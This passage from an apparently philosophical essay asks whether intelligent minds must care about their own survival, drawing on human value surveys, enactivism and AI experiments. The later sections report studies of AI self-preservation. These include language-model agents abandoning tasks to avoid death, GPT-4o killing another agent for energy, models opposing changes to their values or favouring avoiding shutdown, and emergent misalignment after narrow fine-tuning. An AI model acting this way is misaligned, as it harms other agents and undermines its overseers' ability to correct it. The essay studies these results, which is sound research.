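Gallow and Tarsney reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as the same outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference, so Sia is as likely to want to be dead for its own sake as to want to be alive, and the two possibilities balance out. Tarsney's assumption suits the coffee robot better, because the robot places no value on being alive or dead except as a means to its other goals.

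Even so, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the remaining nine at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first option. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will choose the second, because the first would give that outcome only an 11% chance, so neither option gives every agent more power.

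Real decisions about survival are often like this, because protecting oneself takes time and means giving up other opportunities. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself or gather resources would just delay the milk. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and may reveal relatively little about agents with powerful rivals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the more basic objection that these arguments need an account of what it means for something to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support Bostrom's more alarming conclusions.

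These doubts would matter a great deal if relevance required instrumental self-concern. Some goals give an agent no reason to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to kill itself and can do so at once. An agent with such a goal would lack instrumental self-concern, so on this view it couldn't be intelligent. This would be a new limit on final goals, though a mild one. It would allow any goal that took some time and needed the agent's help, including all three of Bostrom's examples and even the goal of dying, if the agent had to survive for a while to achieve it.

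But relevance doesn't seem to depend on self-concern in this way. An agent fetching milk can tell that the traffic lights matter and the shop's wallpaper doesn't, and it could do this just as well if its owner planned to scrap it afterwards. The errand makes the lights relevant, and it would make the battery relevant too if the charge were low. A defender of the orthogonality thesis should therefore say that the final goal determines what is relevant, and that self-concern often follows from that goal. This reply works no matter how many goals give an agent a reason to survive. It requires that a goal unrelated to survival can guide an agent's attention from the start, but the regress argument is no more of a problem for fetching milk than for staying alive.

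## Human variety in final values despite shared biological needs

Human beings satisfy even the metabolic reading, the strictest version of the claim that relevance requires concern, because a human body has to keep finding food and repairing itself or it dies. Yet people want very different things. Some fast for weeks in search of holiness, and others want to conquer their neighbours. Some devote their lives to pure mathematics or stamp collecting, and a few die for what they value. They all have roughly the same bodily needs, so those needs must leave a lot of room for different final goals.

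It is harder to say how much room shared biological needs leave for final values to vary. If Bostrom is right that all human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster" among the minds that could exist, the minds of the ascetic and the stamp collector are similar by that standard.

### Different goals or different ways to the same goal?

One could object that the ascetic, the conqueror and the mathematician all want the same few things and disagree only about how to get them. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, borrow an example from negotiation theory. One friend wants Indian food only for the spice and the other wants Italian only for the noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between people's values may be like this one, between positions people hold for the sake of deeper, more compatible values.

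The example also suggests that we can tell a means from a final value by whether the person would willingly accept a substitute. The friend who wanted Indian food for the spice gives it up without regret, and someone who collects stamps only to pass the time will happily switch to coins. But a mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture usually wants to know whether it is true, and would not be consoled to hear that birdwatching is just as absorbing. So some human variety is only variety in means, but probably not all of it. Even when someone does have a deeper goal, the survival reading requires that goal to be survival, and it is often excitement or admiration instead.

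### What people say they value

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) measured how much people's values have in common. Their survey asked people to rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers sorted most of these values into ten types and compared three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative groups from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations.

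Benevolence, which includes honesty, loyalty and helpfulness, came first in all three sets. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (which includes equality and social justice) came next. Power came last in all three. Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings had exactly the same pattern. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

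All the black African samples and the students in Fiji and the Philippines were exceptions, putting conformity first and giving unusually little weight to self-direction. Some of these data were unreliable because the answers did not clearly separate several of the ten value types, but Schwartz and Bardi think the difference in ranking is real.

These correlations compare averages, so they are weak evidence of how much individuals agree. Two countries that are each half monks and half merchants would have the same averages even if the monks and the merchants agreed about nothing. Power can rank last on average even though a few people in every country want it above all else. The types are also very broad, and someone who prizes independence could use it to study geometry or collect stamps.

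Security ranked fourth for the 13 nations and the teachers, and fifth for the students. One might expect it to rank higher if all human values served survival, but this is weak evidence against that view. People who have always been safe may take safety for granted, as they do breathing, and so not think of it as a guiding principle.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries had moved further apart on 27 of 40 values. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% among Australians and rose from 32% to 49% among Pakistanis.

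Human metabolism did not change in those forty years, so something else must have changed people's values. Wealth may be part of the explanation, since countries with similar incomes per person tended to have similar values. Countries also came to disagree more about whether suicide and euthanasia can be justified, and the spread of their average answers on euthanasia grew by 61%. People can think an act is justified without wanting to do it, but these answers show that societies with the same bodily needs increasingly disagree about whether a person must always put survival first.

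### Cooperation in sixty societies

The strongest evidence of agreement concerns morality. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world and found 3,460 paragraphs that might contain moral judgements. They looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and noted whether people in each society considered them good or bad.

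| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Respecting property** | 218 | 54 |
| **Helping relatives** | 214 | 47 |
| **Helping one's group** | 127 | 44 |
| **Returning favours and injuries** | 151 | 43 |
| **Respecting superiors** | 133 | 35 |
| **Being brave** | 101 | 32 |
| **Dividing disputed goods fairly** | 17 | 9 |

Curry and colleagues found 962 judgements of the seven behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other passages, though, the Chuuk approved of respect for property, and no society in the sample considered any of the seven behaviours bad overall. Fair division appears in only nine societies, partly because the researchers counted it only when it settled or prevented a dispute and left out general praise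 for sharing.

The societies seemed to rank these values differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure this from their sources, but they had the impression that family came before the group in some places and after it in others. Some societies felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others gave up revenge to keep the peace. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom adds that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead.

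The study's main limitation for the orthogonality thesis is that these rules are mostly about how to treat other people while pursuing one's goals. A person can be loyal, brave and respectful of property and still devote a lifetime to chess, prayer or conquering neighboring land. The study is good evidence that human societies share moral rules, but it doesn't show how much their members' final goals have in common.

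### Survival, ancestry or social life?

The values people share could come from their precariousness, their common ancestry or the demands of living together. Precariousness alone explains little, because the most widely shared values are about other people. A bacterium is at least as precarious as a human being, but it doesn't value family loyalty or courage.

Sarma and Hay divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, the effects of human thinking, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first part, they rely on the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on deep brain regions much older than the human cortex. The panic system, for example, makes a young animal distressed when separated from its mother,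 which drives it towards company.

In Sarma and Hay's view, people everywhere love their children and grieve for the dead because they inherited the same emotional systems from the same ancestors. Only some of these systems, such as fear, are mainly about staying alive. The account also helps to explain the variety in final values, since thinking and history could shape the same few emotions in many ways. Sarma and Hay offer it as a basis for further research and do not test it. They accept the orthogonality thesis and see no conflict between it and their account.

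Tigers are mammals too, and they care for their cubs, but adults mostly live alone and have little use for rules about loyalty or dividing the spoils, which seem to come from living in groups. Schwartz and Bardi trace values to the needs of the body, of people who have to coordinate with each other, and of groups that have to survive. They suggest that benevolence ranks first because families and other close groups would fall apart without it. Self-direction ranks high because a society needs people who will work and think of new ideas, and pleasure has a modest place because people who are denied it stop contributing.

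They call this explanation tentative, and it is partly circular, because they derived their ten types of value from the same three needs. To guard against omissions, researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing, but none expressed a new kind of motive.

Bostrom thinks that an intelligent alien that also evolved in a social species might well be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. A machine that had to work to keep existing, but had no mammalian ancestors and no companions, might share very few of the values people have in common.

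### How a habit gets standards of its own

The enactive approach has to explain why creatures whose first concern is survival end up caring about so many other things. Jonas called survival "the mother-value of all values". Andreas Weber, who wrote *Life after Kant* with Varela, seems to have taken this literally. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, he implied that everything of value to an organism ultimately gets its value from metabolism.

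Di Paolo and colleagues disagree. They argue that metabolism may explain why a smoker is addicted, but that smoking is not about survival in the way breathing is. When someone takes an overdose of sleeping pills, the body still works to stay alive even though the person has tried to die. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore define value more broadly, as how much a situation affects the survival of any precarious, self-sustaining process that has its own identity. A living cell is one such process, and a habit may be another.

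A habit helps to keep itself going, as a cell does. *Bringing Forth Within* quotes Barandiaran as saying that a habit "can take on a life of its own". Someone who runs every morning, for example, gets fitter and goes to bed earlier, which makes the next run easier. A month of rain could end the habit, so it would be bad for the habit even if it did the runner no harm.

Habits also combine into larger identities. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine Alice, a professional cellist, amateur mountain climber and vegan activist. A difficult climb might injure her hand and stop her from rehearsing, and a rehearsal might clash with an important climb. Her body's need for food and warmth doesn't determine which of the two she should give up, so she has to consider how each choice would affect the rest of her life.

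Other people can add standards that no individual chose. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) argues that an interaction can become partly autonomous. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor and both keep stepping to the same side, the interaction continues although neither wants it to. Something similar may be true of stamp collecting, on a larger scale. Its clubs, catalogues and ideas about rarity existed before most of today's collectors were born, and newcomers learn from them to care about printing errors, which nobody needs in order to live.

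This explanation fits human beings much better than Weber's does, but it removes most of the restriction on goals. One could infer a good deal about an intelligent creature's final goals from its need to stay alive if all value came from metabolism. But if habits and social practices create values of their own, that need rules out only ways of life that nobody could keep up.

The broader account might still rule out goals that don't belong to any lasting pattern of activity. A person proves a particular theorem only once, so repetition can't sustain that goal. An enactivist would presumably answer that the goal belongs to the wider life of a mathematician. By the same reasoning, though, counting the sand on Boracay could belong to the wider life of someone who counts things.

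Di Paolo and colleagues leave open whether real values require a living body, but they ask for whom values without one would be good or bad. If a living body is necessary, this mainly restricts what a paperclip maker could be made of, as the metabolic reading does.

### Can one habit take over?

A critic of Bostrom could still argue that a healthy mind has many habits that keep each other in check, and that a mind devoted to one thing would be damaged. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese define a bad habit roughly as one that sustains itself but is bad for the person, because it keeps overriding other habits that the situation calls for. In an addict, one habit dominates all the others. The paperclip maker looks like an extreme case of this, since it lets nothing compete with paperclips.

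Addicts can be very resourceful. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese point out that acting on a bad habit can take creativity, as when someone tries to smoke undetected on a long flight or smuggles drugs into a rehabilitation clinic. The smuggler has to notice which nurse checks the bags and which visitor she never searches. This requires picking out what is relevant in an unfamiliar place, in pursuit of a goal that may be killing the person who has it.

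Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also say that addiction narrows what a person responds to, so that hobbies and friends no longer attract attention. This might make the addict worse at many tasks, but most of what the addict stops responding to is of no use to the addiction. A paperclip maker could lose all interest in music and still follow the steel market closely, because steel is useful for its goal. The human evidence suggests that a single dominant goal makes a mind narrower, but not that it makes the mind unable to plan.

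### People who give up their lives

The hardest cases for the survival reading are people who knowingly die for something else. Curry and colleagues quote a passage in which the Maasai warrior ideal includes an "ascetic commitment to self-sacrifice" in battle. But a warrior may hope to survive, so a hunger striker is a clearer test. Hunger strikers need food more urgently every day and have it within reach, yet some refuse it until they die. For much of that time, they can still negotiate and judge which news matters to their cause.

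If survival were the only possible final goal of an intelligent mind, or if it always came first, self-sacrifice could not happen. One reply is that natural selection favours some kinds of self-sacrifice. Curry and colleagues explain that a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry copies of it. This may explain why people are willing to die for their families, but it counts against the survival reading, because the sacrifice benefits the gene, not the person who dies. As with the animal that avoids a bitter taste, the origin of the motive does not settle what it is about.

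Enactivists could reply instead that the hunger striker is protecting another identity, that of a believer or a loyal member of a movement. But an identity made of one person's habits dies with that person. If the movement survives, the hunger striker has died for something that other people will carry on. One could call the movement a larger self, but "self-concern" would then cover anything a person was willing to die for, and a machine that dismantled itself to benefit a paperclip factory would have it too.

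A better reply is that most hunger strikers want to live, which is why their refusal to eat puts pressure on a government and why people call it a sacrifice. They have self-concern, but something else outweighs it. These cases refute the claim that self-concern must outweigh everything else, but they are compatible with inclusion, the claim that every intelligent mind values its own existence to some degree. The same is true of ascetics, mathematicians and stamp collectors, nearly all of whom eat and avoid pain and danger.

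### Billions of people and one lineage

Any limits on an intelligent mind's final goals must allow everything that intelligent people have wanted for its own sake. The variety of these values is enough to refute any theory on which all values serve survival, but it doesn't show that a mind could want only paperclips, since there is no known case of a person who wanted nothing else.

All humans share ancestry, so for a question about every possible mind, billions of people count as a single case. Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, called Galton's problem, when they compare societies. If two neighbouring societies have the same custom, one may have copied it from the other, so they shouldn't count as two independent cases. Curry and colleagues used a sample of sixty societies designed to reduce this problem. Schwartz and Bardi checked for it by comparing each nation with its neighbours,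 and found that, outside Africa, nations agreed with their neighbours hardly more than with the rest of the world. Choosing societies carefully can reduce the effect of copying, but it can't remove the ancestry that all humans share.

Both sides can use Bostrom's point that human minds form a tight cluster. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can say that if nearly identical brains produce both monks and conquerors, very different minds should produce a much wider range of goals. A critic can answer that every monk and conqueror started life as a hungry baby afraid of being left alone, and that perhaps no mind can become intelligent without a similar start.

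Bostrom repeats a joke of Yudkowsky's that illustrates the danger of generalising from people. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive, mistaking a fact about human beings for a fact about intelligent creatures in general. Anyone who concludes from the human case that all intelligent minds must care about themselves may be making the same mistake. Testing that conclusion would require a capable mind with a different origin.

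## Evidence from artificial learning systems

Language models are the closest thing so far to a capable mind with an origin different from ours. The difference is only partial because they learned from human writing, but they have no metabolism and do nothing to keep themselves running. By late 2026 they were outperforming experts at some open-ended work, which they should be bad at if a mind needs self-concern to tell what is relevant in open-ended situations.

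### Choosing the next experiment

Research is a good test of judging what matters, because most of the countless experiments a scientist could run would be a waste of time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the text to train a language model on. The model being tested described an experiment in words, a second model wrote the code and ran it, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single chip, or after 120 hours by the clock.

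Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same second model under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide mainly because results differed so much between problems.

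The experts wasted more hours than Opus 5.5 did, although they presumably cared about their reputations and their lives. Opus 5.5 faced no consequences for wasting time.

The problems did come with a clear goal and a quick score, which made them less open-ended. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores. But in almost every run without the rule, the model made its own test, often from public data it guessed would resemble the hidden one, rather than getting stuck listing irrelevant datasets as Dennett's R2D1 would have.

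*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where caring might matter more. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this choice by having models propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of their proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. Someone who thinks caring is essential could attribute this to its absence. But originality is a demanding standard. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions.

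### Three ways to explain capable models

A defender of the concern claim can deny that these models grasp relevance. Jaeger would call their work mimicry, and López-Díaz and Gershenson write that an AI system can acquire impressive skill while lacking "intrinsic viability", meaning an existence of its own to maintain. This may be true, but a skilled mimic is still intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so the defender has to name a task at which the mimic will fail. The task named in 1960 was working out which kind of pen the box was in. Choosing research problems is a better candidate now, but it may not last, because the efficiency of the leading models on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

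A simpler view is that the models can tell what is relevant without having any concern of their own, because their training was broad enough for what they learned to carry over to problems nobody had posed before. If so, the concern claim is false and so the constitutive objection fails, although the rationalists' objections to Bostrom's thesis would still need an answer.

The remaining possibility is that models acquire human concern from text, as Heylighen suggests when he says that they absorb people's values from it. The implication for the orthogonality thesis depends on whether a model can have the human sense of what matters without having human goals. If it can't learn one without the other, the text it learns from limits its goals, rather than any need to survive. If further training can then replace the goals and leave the skill, the text doesn't limit them either.

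### A network that depends on what it sees

Another approach is to give a learner something to lose and see whether it learns better. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried this in *Need is All You Need* with a small neural network that sorted images of handwritten digits. The network could "ingest" or reject each digit. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate (how much it changes in response to each example), and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. Either change can do harm, because a network with a very low rate hardly learns and one with a very high rate keeps overwriting what it has learned.

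At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network identified the current digit and simulated a copy of itself with the altered learning rate. If the copy classified recent images more accurately than the network did, the network ingested the digit.

Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 was labelled 9 and every image of a 9 was labelled 0. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the needy one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the needy network kept improving.

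Man and colleagues attribute the network's performance to its "skin in the game". Their results show that adjusting the learning rate helps in a fast-changing environment, but it is less clear that vulnerability helped. They compared the network with one whose rate stayed fixed and one whose rate varied at random, but not with one that could adjust its rate at any time, without waiting for a suitable digit, or with standard engineering methods for adjusting the rate. In their pseudocode, the network's own guess about the digit determines which way the rate moves, so a misread digit can't move it the wrong way. The network also evaluates eating a digit by whether it would classify images more accurately afterwards. A healthy learning rate is therefore a means to accuracy, much as a charged battery is a means to delivering coffee.

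The experiment is more informative about what a system can care about. A 7 is not nourishing in itself. The researchers decided that high digits would speed up learning, and they could just as well have chosen odd ones. If designers can tie a system's condition to anything they like, they could build a machine that ran down unless it made paperclips. On the strict survival reading, that machine's final goal would still be survival, but steel prices would matter to it as sugar matters to a bacterium.

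The neuroscientist Damasio later worked with Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) on *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which extends the idea to agents that can be damaged and die. They argue that an agent trying to last a long time in an unpredictable world must keep many future options open, and that this requires learning what causes what, because responses memorised for one setting will fail in the next. They propose studying this with reinforcement learning.

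This is a plausible route to general intelligence, but a paperclip maker with a long future would have the same reason to keep its options open and learn how the world works.

Precariousness alone doesn't make a system very intelligent. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes simulated cells that all follow the same rule and together maintain a pattern. The pattern lasts only as long as the cells keep producing it, so it is precarious in roughly the way a living cell is, but it can't plan.

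### Language models that can starve

Some language models already appear to have self-concern. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a simulated grid with scattered food. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

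In one experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. Some had a safe path, while others had to cross poison that, according to their instructions, would soon kill them. The table shows how often the agents followed the instruction to fetch the treasure.

| Model | Safe path | Poisoned path |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 33% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 100% | 33% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 100% | 33% |
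| **GPT-4o-mini** | 50% | 33% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100% | 83% |
| **GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 100% | 100% |

Three models always carried out the task when it was safe, but abandoned it two-thirds of the time when poison in the way would kill them. GPT-4o-mini's results are weaker evidence because it failed half the time even without poison. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the 33% who still did the task may be two agents out of six.

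The models that walked into the poison every time were among the larger ones. If capability depended on strong self-concern, we would expect them to be among the smaller ones.

Masumori and Ikegami trace what they call a survival instinct to human writing. People constantly describe decisions made to stay alive, and a model that learns to predict such text learns the pattern. They leave open whether the result is a real goal or only a sophisticated imitation.

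Another of their experiments fits imitation well. Two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o killed its neighbour for energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". They suggest that the original attacks may therefore have come from a real instinct rather than from playing to win. But a model that was continuing a story would also behave differently if the genre changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had mostly refused to die for treasure, gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of trials, as a decent character in a survival story might. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, attacked half the time with or without the extra sentence.

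A more basic reason for doubt is that no model was in danger. When an agent died, the model controlling it was unharmed and could play the next one, so at most the models were protecting a character. *The Energy Society* (2026), which describes another simulation of survival pressure, notes that language models can stand in for people in such studies because they encode so much human behaviour.

Researchers can also adjust a model's character. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a self-preserving personality. Shifting the model along this direction changes the behaviour. Researchers could therefore reduce self-preservation in one of two copies of a model and see whether that copy became worse at judging what is relevant, as the survival reading predicts.

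In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved from the simulated grid to the internet. They built six agents on language models from several companies and assigned them no task. Each agent started with a budget of $600, every call to a model used up part of it, and running out counted as death. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. An agent first earned money on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of its essays for $5.

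This was partly because many websites demand a phone number or block automated visitors. But Masumori and colleagues observed that a model is much better at solving a problem someone gives it than at finding and solving problems that affect its own persistence. An enactivist could say that we should expect this of a system with no real concern for itself. On the survival reading, however, other skills grow out of the ability to look after oneself, and these models had acquired other skills without it.

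Even the agents' modest efforts to persist may have come from their instructions. The software originally included a rule against pursuing self-preservation. The researchers removed that rule and described the agents as "artificial life", and spontaneous activity then rose steeply, although other changes around the same time make the cause uncertain. The agents also pursued things other than staying alive, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

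### Why large models have similar preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models had similar goals, although one might expect goals to vary widely if models have no self-concern to limit them. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models chose more consistently, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled cases. Their preferences also affected their open-ended answers, in which they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

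The more capable the models were, the more similar their preferences were, which is the pattern convergence would produce. Some preferences concerned the models themselves. In its choices, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar preferences because their training data overlaps. The paper's political results support this. The models also clustered in their preferences about US government policies, and it is hard to see how a need to survive would give a machine opinions about immigration or healthcare there. Galton's problem arises here too, since 23 models trained on much of the same internet text aren't 23 independent cases.

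*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested what the training text contributes by changing only the text across four models of equal size. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered questions asking them to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, meaning one that went against what people would want from an AI. The misaligned action often had an obvious use to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown.

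| Training text | Misaligned choices, on topics the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Stories of badly behaved AI added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Stories of well-behaved AI added** | 9% | 6% |

None of these models had anything to lose, so self-concern can't explain the differences between them. Changing the text lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. The models had nearly equal skill but very different preferences, as Bostrom's thesis would lead one to expect. This is only a small demonstration, because the models were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and choosing between two written answers is quite different from pursuing a goal.

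Other experiments suggest that a model's values are hard to change one at a time. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took a model that had already had safety training and trained it further on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues got similar effects with risky financial advice and even with downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum. They varied the training schedule but found no version in which a model learned the bad advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

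This is evidence against the idea that trainers can set each of a model's goals separately, but the effect may not be very stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed enough to reverse it, and that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests.

If the effect is real, it can be explained without reference to survival. Zhang and colleagues describe one explanation, that models learn whole personalities from human writing. Someone who gives reckless financial advice in a book is usually reckless in other ways, so training that strengthens one trait may strengthen the others. Another explanation is that the new training overwrites some of the model's earlier safety training. The model has no more at stake than before in either case. The results also count against Heylighen's view that knowledge and good values come together in language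 models, since a little narrow training can separate them.

Training on the same text could still give every model human self-concern, because the people who wrote it wanted to stay alive. But the models that made the fewest misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment were trained on the same ordinary text as the others, plus 1% more. Showing that concern itself makes goals converge would require an experiment in which all the models are trained on the same text but only some have to maintain themselves.

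## Whether the permitted goals would be good for people

If a capable machine had to care about itself, the range of goals it could have would be narrower than Bostrom supposed, but the remaining goals would not necessarily be better for people. Nobody could build a capable machine that wanted only to make paperclips or only to help people, because either machine would also have to care about itself.

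Some researchers would like to build the second machine. Russell, whose coffee robot would guard its off switch, has proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compares this principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's third law tells a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two, and Russell thinks this law is unnecessary. As *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* explains, his machine would attach no value to its own existence, although it would still avoid damage. On the survival reading, such a machine could never become very intelligent, so a design meant to keep people safe would be impossible too.

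### How far an agent can care

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, they argue that intelligence and compassion grow together. They call the gap between a system's current state and its best state "stress". They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find ways to relieve it.

They compare agents by what they call a cognitive light cone, which shows how far away in space and time an agent's largest goals can lie. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or be affected by it, given that nothing travels faster than light. A bacterium's goals extend to the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something happening 100 miles away in two months, while people work for things that will happen after they are dead.

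The cone measures what an agent can care about, which may differ from what it can affect. A chess player might be able to force a win in twelve moves but never aim for it, because they can't see that far ahead. People can also care about things they have no power to change.

Doctor and colleagues think a simple change could lead an agent from self-concern to compassion. Every agent starts by relieving its own stress, which it detects with sensors that monitor its condition. If those sensors also monitored others, the agent would try to relieve their stress too. Its cone would widen, which on their account would make it more intelligent.

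Doctor and colleagues give the example of the cells in an animal's body. Channels called gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells. When something injures one cell, calcium may rush into it and spread through the channels to the next, with nothing to show which cell it came from. A connected cell can't hurt its neighbour without suffering the same effects within seconds. Doctor and colleagues say that the cells are as selfish as before, but cooperate because the self they serve has grown. Cells that lose these connections may start treating the rest of the body as surroundings, as happens in cancer.

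The same example suggests a limit to this kind of compassion. The cells of a lion look after one another, but the lion still eats antelopes, because no gap junctions connect its cells to theirs.

### Wide goals that are not kind

Bostrom's paperclip maker wants paperclips in all the space and time it could affect. Its cone is far wider than that of a nurse who cares about the patients on one ward. We therefore can't tell from the width of an agent's cone whether its goals are kind.

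Doctor and colleagues consider a similar objection. They compare the vow of a Bodhisattva in Buddhism, to attain perfect knowledge for the sake of all living beings, with a vow to subjugate everyone in time and space for one's own pleasure. Both vows cover the whole universe, but Doctor and colleagues argue that one person's wishes are limited and predictable, whereas a Bodhisattva has to learn the needs of infinitely many different beings. A harder case is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture, who wants nothing for himself and tries to prevent every being from awakening. They answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less knowledge and effort than helping everyone.

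These answers replace a goal's reach with how much an agent must know and do to achieve it. By this standard, making paperclips may well demand less than universal compassion, but a cruel goal could demand just as much as compassion. A demon who wanted to do to each being whatever would hurt it most would have to study everyone as closely as a Bodhisattva does and keep finding new methods as its victims adapted. Even if kindness demanded the most intelligence, a very intelligent agent could still choose something easier, as a great mathematician can spend the day on crosswords.

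The link between wider goals and intelligence is also weaker than it looks. Doctor and colleagues draw a new Bodhisattva's cone as infinite from the moment of the vow, though they accept that the person's mind will mostly work as it did before. Taking the vow does not immediately make someone better at prediction or planning, the skills Bostrom means by intelligence.

### Does seeing hunger lead to sharing?

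Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what would lead self-concerned agents to help others. They trained simulated agents with rewards like those in Keramati and Gutkin's model, so each agent was rewarded for meeting its own needs. The simplest experiment imitated studies of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had all the food, and at each step it could eat or feed its Partner. A fed agent had a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it received food. The run ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row.

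A Possessor that cared only about its own energy rarely shared. Letting it see its Partner's energy made little difference. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added part of the Partner's drive to its own:

D = D<sub>Possessor</sub> + w × D<sub>Partner</sub>, with w = 0.5.

The Possessor was now worse off whenever its Partner was hungry. When it couldn't see the Partner's energy level, it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, but it was more selective when it could see the level.

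In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions and work out the Partner's energy from signals that stood in for facial expressions. The pair survived about 350 steps on average when the Possessor used these signals only as information, about 2,150 when the Partner's estimated hunger counted towards the Possessor's own drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 when the Possessor could use the signals both ways.

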